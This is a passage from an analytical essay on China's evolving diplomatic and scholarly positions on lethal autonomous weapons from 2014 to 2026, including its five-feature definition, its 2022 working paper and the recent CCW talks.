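The rest of the paper was more cautious. The delegation said autonomous weapons were suited to missions under nuclear, biological or chemical threat, but warned that they would make wars cheaper and easier to start. It asked states to be careful in using the weapons until they found a solution, and above all not to use them indiscriminately against civilians. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so this request added little, and it was much weaker than the moratorium Heyns had proposed. The delegation also supported further discussion "in the form of expert meetings". It did not ask for a formal group, but the conference later created one by consensus,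 so China did not block it.

### Banning use and banning development

The delegation did not use the word "ban" in the paper, though the comparison with blinding lasers implies one. The laser protocol bans only use and transfer, so a similar protocol on autonomous weapons would still allow states to develop, test, manufacture and stockpile them.

Campaigners called for a broader ban that would cover development and production as well as use. In April 2016, Algeria asked for a treaty that would also cover design, testing, acquisition and transfer.

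Chemical weapons illustrate the difference. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war, but many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and several built up large stocks. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which China had cited against Boothby and Jensen, prohibited developing, producing and stockpiling them.

There are reasonable arguments for banning only the use of autonomous weapons. Much of the technology is civilian, and the Czech Republic had warned in 2014 that prohibiting research on autonomous weapons would be difficult because of its close links to civilian robotics. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, however, told the 2015 meeting that a ban would not hold back beneficial uses of AI. Inspectors would also find it difficult to detect a forbidden program on a military computer, although proving that an army had used one in battle might not be much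 easier.

However, a ban on use alone would not have dealt with China's worry in 2015 about the strategic balance, which can shift as soon as one side has a new weapon, even if nobody fires it. Rivals who knew that an army had many armed robots would want their own. A ban on use would do more about China's other worry, that the weapons would make wars easier to start, provided that states expected each other to obey the ban.

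### A legal proposal or a way to keep options open

Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sees "strategic ambiguity" in China's position. She thinks China may want to sound sympathetic to a ban while remaining free to build the weapons. She points out that the Chinese military has traditionally treated international law as something to exploit, an approach it calls legal warfare. Support for a ban could also put pressure on the United States and other democracies, where public opinion on such weapons matters more.

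Much of her evidence is from April 2018. By then China had dropped its support for a binding protocol from its new position paper, and days later it called for a ban limited to use. This is weak evidence of what China intended in 2016, because its position may have changed in between. In 2017 it had adopted a national plan for developing AI, and a country that expects to lead in a technology has less reason to restrict it than one that expects the technology to be used against it.

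The record from 2014 to 2016 gives Kania's reading some support. In April 2016 China declined to offer a definition, and in December it made a definition the precondition for everything else. Because the CCW works by consensus, China could then hold up a treaty by not agreeing to any proposed wording. China took a different approach to weapons that armies already had. Reaching Critical Will reported that in November 2015 it joined Pakistan and Russia in opposing renewed talks on mines other than anti-personnel mines, chiefly anti-vehicle mines. This fits the balance that Zhu's report describes, in which humanitarian concerns count for more when the military disadvantage is small.

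China's December 2016 proposal for a binding protocol did, however, follow naturally from its arguments since 2015 that precautions were better than regrets and that national reviews were not enough. Kania herself notes, citing the political scientist Iain Johnston, that China has accepted some arms-control treaties that constrain it. She also doubts that its military would deploy fully autonomous weapons, since its commanders value central control and hesitate to give even their human subordinates much freedom.

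If she is right about the commanders, China could have meant what it proposed, because a ban on use would have required it to give up little. For the same reason, the proposal is weak evidence of how much China would have given up. A draft definition, or a willingness to discuss limits on development, would have been better evidence, but China offered neither in these years. The proposal looks sincere but was too limited to constrain China. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs later said it supported negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", without specifying the conditions.

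## How later Chinese scholars took up the subject, 2017 to 2026

The earliest known articles on autonomous weapons in China's international-relations journals date from 2018, two years after the last informal meeting in Geneva. Liu Yangyue and Dong Qingling published articles that year, as did Xu Nengwu and Ge Hongchang, who wrote together. In 2019 Xu and Long Kun surveyed the Geneva dispute in 国际安全研究 (*Journal of International Security Studies*), which had also published Liu. Liu taught at the National University of Defense Technology, Niu Yifeng's university, and Long was a master's student there.

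### What the strategists took from the early years

Liu (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons in the Context of Global Security Governance*, divided the dispute into questions of concept, ethics and security. Liu thought that moral objections, above all to machines that kill on their own, drove arms control more than security concerns did. Other new technologies carry similar risks, and states still have strong strategic reasons to develop and use autonomous weapons, so the major powers are reluctant to agree to much. Liu therefore thought a concrete control regime unlikely and preferred "soft law", norms that do not legally bind states.

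This differed greatly from the binding protocol China had proposed in December 2016. Liu's own objection may also apply to soft law, since military incentives strong enough to keep a state out of a treaty are probably strong enough to make it ignore a norm. The best argument for soft law is that states can agree on it sooner and then criticise each other for departing from it.

Later writers were no more hopeful than the earlier ones. In *智能武器* ("Intelligent weapons"), Huang Zhong (2020) thought a new arms race was unavoidable and expected the power gap between rich and poor countries to widen, as China's delegation had feared in 2015. In *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("The international security challenges of AI and their governance"), Zhu Rongsheng, Feng Ziwen and colleagues (2023) found that states and campaigners were pursuing several approaches, including a complete ban, and concluded that none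 would prevail soon.

Xu and Long sorted the Geneva dispute into technical, ethical, legal and military questions. Experts had spoken under the same four headings at the first meeting in May 2014, so the early meetings may well have shaped how Chinese scholars organised the subject.

There is less evidence that later scholars used the Chinese writing of 2014 to 2016. The literature list in another article by Long and Xu, published in 2020, includes no Chinese work on these weapons from before 2018. Zhu Qichao and Long Kun (2019) gave a similar list of representative research in *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will change future war"), their review of *Army of None* by the American analyst Paul Scharre. That list has two Chinese articles, both from 2018, and English works going back to 2008. Long helped write both lists, so the second adds little independent support.

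Neither list is good evidence that no earlier Chinese work existed. Long and Xu's list omits Du Yanyong and Xu Yingjin, who had written about military robots by 2016, so it could also have omitted a law article that nobody has found yet. Strategists may not read ethics journals. The lists do suggest that the early philosophers had little influence on these authors. Zhu and Long's list includes an English work by Patrick Lin, whose writing the Fudan paper had also cited, so the philosophers and strategists were apparently reading some of the same American writers, though not each other's work.

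### Does it matter who identifies the target?

Long and Xu described autonomy in terms of the task, the human role and the sophistication of the machine. This is Scharre's framework, and Long had helped translate his book into Chinese.

The task matters because a drone that lands itself, for example, may still need a pilot to fire its missile. The human role comes in three degrees. A semi-autonomous system waits for a person's approval, a supervised one acts while a person watches and can step in, and a fully autonomous one completes the whole cycle alone. To explain sophistication, Scharre calls an old thermostat that reacts to a single temperature automatic, a programmable one automated, and a driverless car that plans its own route autonomous. The more complex a system is, the harder it is for its user to predict.

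A weapon can follow simple rules and still fire without anyone's approval. Considering the complexity of its rules separately from the need for human approval clears up much of the confusion between 自动 (automatic) and 自主 (autonomous).

Long and Xu also made a bolder legal claim, that humanitarian law governs the result of distinguishing between targets, not who or what does it. If that is right, a machine that tells soldiers from civilians well enough satisfies the rule, and the law does not separately prohibit leaving the job to a machine. The claim has some force, because the rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians without specifying whether a person or a sensor must identify them, and armies already rely on sensors.

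Whether a decision to attack meets the rules on precautions and proportionality depends on what the people making it knew, or should have found out, at the time. Suppose an officer sends an armed drone over a town without finding out who is there, and by luck it hits only an army truck. The officer has still ignored the duty to take all feasible precautions, which falls on those who plan or decide on an attack. Another officer might check carefully and destroy a van that all the available evidence showed to be carrying ammunition, only to learn that a family was inside. That result does not prove a violation. Proportionality likewise compares the harm and the advantage that the attacker expects, rather than those that follow.

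Zhu and Long had praised Scharre for insisting that the laws of war bind people, not machines, and agreed that people must keep control over life-and-death decisions if the law is to keep working. Long's later position is compatible with this only if it is narrowed to say that a machine may do the sorting, provided that a person can judge beforehand whether it will sort well enough in that place and at that time. The narrower position is defensible, but it reopens the argument about how much a person must know and control, which Long's broader claim would have avoided.

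Zhu and Long argue that weighing harm to civilians is easy in space or the deep sea, where there are none, and very hard in a crowded city. A robot could recognise a captured soldier fairly easily but would struggle with one who is surrendering or wounded, because it cannot tell when someone is pretending. They add that the ban on weapons causing unnecessary suffering hardly applies to autonomous weapons, since it concerns how a weapon injures people rather than how it makes decisions. This complicates China's repeated comparison of autonomous weapons with blinding lasers, which states banned because of the injury they cause.

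### China's definition of 2018

In April 2018 China finally described lethal autonomous weapons, listing five features that Kania quotes. The weapon is lethal, it operates without human intervention or control while it carries out its task, and nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets", and it learns from its surroundings, expanding its abilities beyond what people expect.

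Kania points out that this description would not cover a weapon that either has a working shutdown switch or can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. China also wrote in 2018 that the talks should not start from any premise that might impede the development of AI. China's air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day that China announced its support for a ban on use.

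Chinese delegates have disputed that the definition is narrow, according to interviews relayed in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post on an online forum. Their view may have been sincere, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording. A ban on weapons with all five features would mostly forbid weapons that armies already may not use, because a weapon that kills regardless of its target is unlawful. Few commanders would also want a weapon they could not aim or stop.

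Of the five conditions, the impossibility of stopping the weapon has the best strategic case behind it. Zhu and Long report that Scharre worries about leaders who want to end a war and cannot call off their machines. He compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because news of the peace had not reached them. That danger exists whether or not the weapon also learns or kills at random, which is a reason to treat this condition separately from the other four.

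### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) instead uses the same five features to describe "unacceptable" systems. It proposes that states prohibit these and regulate "acceptable" ones. An acceptable system may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. It must also comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

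China proposed that a legal instrument modelled on the blinding-laser protocol could prohibit systems with all five features. It wanted "tiered and categorized" regulation for the rest, with each country choosing its own measures according to its national situation. It was now recommending the kind of national self-policing it had criticised in 2016 for nearly every autonomous weapon that an army might build. It also said that countries should train the people who develop and use the weapons and keep some human involvement throughout a system's life.

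China had also become more hopeful about the technology. Its December 2016 position paper said that these weapons could not make proportionate decisions. In 2022 it treated proportionality as a condition that some highly autonomous systems could meet, and said that military AI should help to protect civilians. It did not explain why its view had changed. Machines had improved in those six years, though Zhu and Long had written in 2019 that AI still lacked the moral reasoning that proportionality requires.

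### A radar-hunting munition under both definitions

An existing type of weapon, the loitering munition, helps show how the definitions differ. One roughly like the Israeli Harpy dives on any radar whose signals match its stored list, without anyone approving the strike. Zhu and Long follow Scharre in classing the Harpy as fully autonomous.

Under the definition used by the ICRC it is plainly an autonomous weapon, because it selects and attacks its target without human intervention.

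China's 2022 criteria give a more complicated answer:

| Feature of an unacceptable system | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes, it carries an explosive warhead |
| No human intervention or control during the task | Yes, if nobody intervenes after launch |
| Impossible to stop | Only if operators have no way to call it off |
| Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Probably not, since it attacks only matching radars |
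| Learns and expands its abilities | No, its list is fixed |

The fourth answer is debatable. The munition is selective about its target, but it does not distinguish between a radar in an empty field and one beside a hospital. Because the munition does not learn, it lacks the fifth feature, which is enough to put it outside the class that China proposed to prohibit.

The weapon is probably acceptable if an operator uses it lawfully and can call it off at any moment over a radio link. If it flies without a link, people cannot suspend it "at any time", so it does not meet the criteria for acceptable systems either. China had asked states to sort autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but a weapon that armies already have would then fit neither category.

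China left the list open, writing that the features "include but [are] not limited to" the five, and asked for more specific criteria on autonomy and learning. But if a weapon must have every feature on the list to be prohibited, adding more would make the prohibited class even smaller. It would be better to prohibit any system that fails the test for acceptable systems. That would be a serious restriction, covering any autonomous weapon that its operators cannot suspend, including the munition without a radio link. The 2022 paper does not commit China to this.

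### How foreign scholars read the Chinese texts

Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, suggests that a Chinese military researcher who is worried about accountability will summarise Western scholars who share the worry instead of saying that the army should be worried, because making policy recommendations is the Communist Party's prerogative. Metcalf's example is a 2021 article on the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons by Zhang and Yang of the National University of Defense Technology. The military funded the research, and every work the article cites is from outside China. Zhang and Yang discuss collateral damage and the responsibility gap, and conclude that the best weapon system at present combines people and machines.

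This is plausible but difficult to test. A researcher might also summarise Western work because most of the literature is Western, or because a supervisor asked for a survey. Some military authors in Metcalf's own material were more direct. In 2020 Wu and Qiao warned in the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, that responsibility for a smart weapon's mistakes would be spread across designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors. Du had feared a similar "organised irresponsibility" in 2017. A year after Wu and Qiao's warning, the newspaper printed a debate in which Liang expected unmanned systems to do almost all the fighting, while Hong insisted that people must keep the "right to fire". Metcalf infers that the military, and by extension the Party, was undecided. An editor may simply have wanted a lively page, but the Party did allow officers to read both views.

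In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) find "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of the human role, despite its repeated support for a ban. The 2022 paper supports their finding. Approving every shot and watching a screen with a stop button both give a person some control, and China's conditions for acceptable systems do not clearly require more than the stop button. Kania noted in 2018 that the Chinese military seemed fairly comfortable with people in a supervisory role.

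Gerald Mako reaches a harsher conclusion in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He argues that because China would prohibit only weapons with all five features, the ban would not cover many systems that China is developing, including some that might break humanitarian law in practice. He adds that responsibility becomes harder to assign when a system is highly autonomous but has some "appropriate" human involvement. The worked example supports his argument about the five-feature threshold. He is less convincing when he presents "meaningful human control" as China's consistent line, because China dismissed that phrase as vague in 2016 and wrote only of "human control" in 2022.

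### China's position in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 China told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". Mako takes this to mean after states agree on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. The next month the committee adopted a resolution calling for the Geneva group to complete the elements of such an instrument. Mako reports that 156 states supported the resolution, the United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

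China (2025) submitted its most recent known paper to the CCW on 27 November. Much of it concerns landmines. On autonomous weapons, China called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" and wanted the expert group to make substantive progress "as soon as possible". In 2015 it had asked whether the CCW was the only appropriate forum. The 2025 paper said military AI should comply with humanitarian law and that states should balance legitimate security needs against humanitarian concerns. It did not repeat the five features or ask for a treaty.

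The choice of forum matters because the CCW decides by consensus. Bode and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese, Russian and American practice and concluded that the differences made agreement there difficult. They thought regulation was still possible if some states led a separate process. China's preference for the CCW would keep the talks where any large military power can block them, but it would also keep those powers involved.

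Searches found no Chinese paper on the subject from 2026. The CCW's seventh review conference ended that November without an agreement to negotiate a new protocol. The expert group will keep drafting rules until 2028 and will recommend whether they should be binding, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* ("No agreement to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons"). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.
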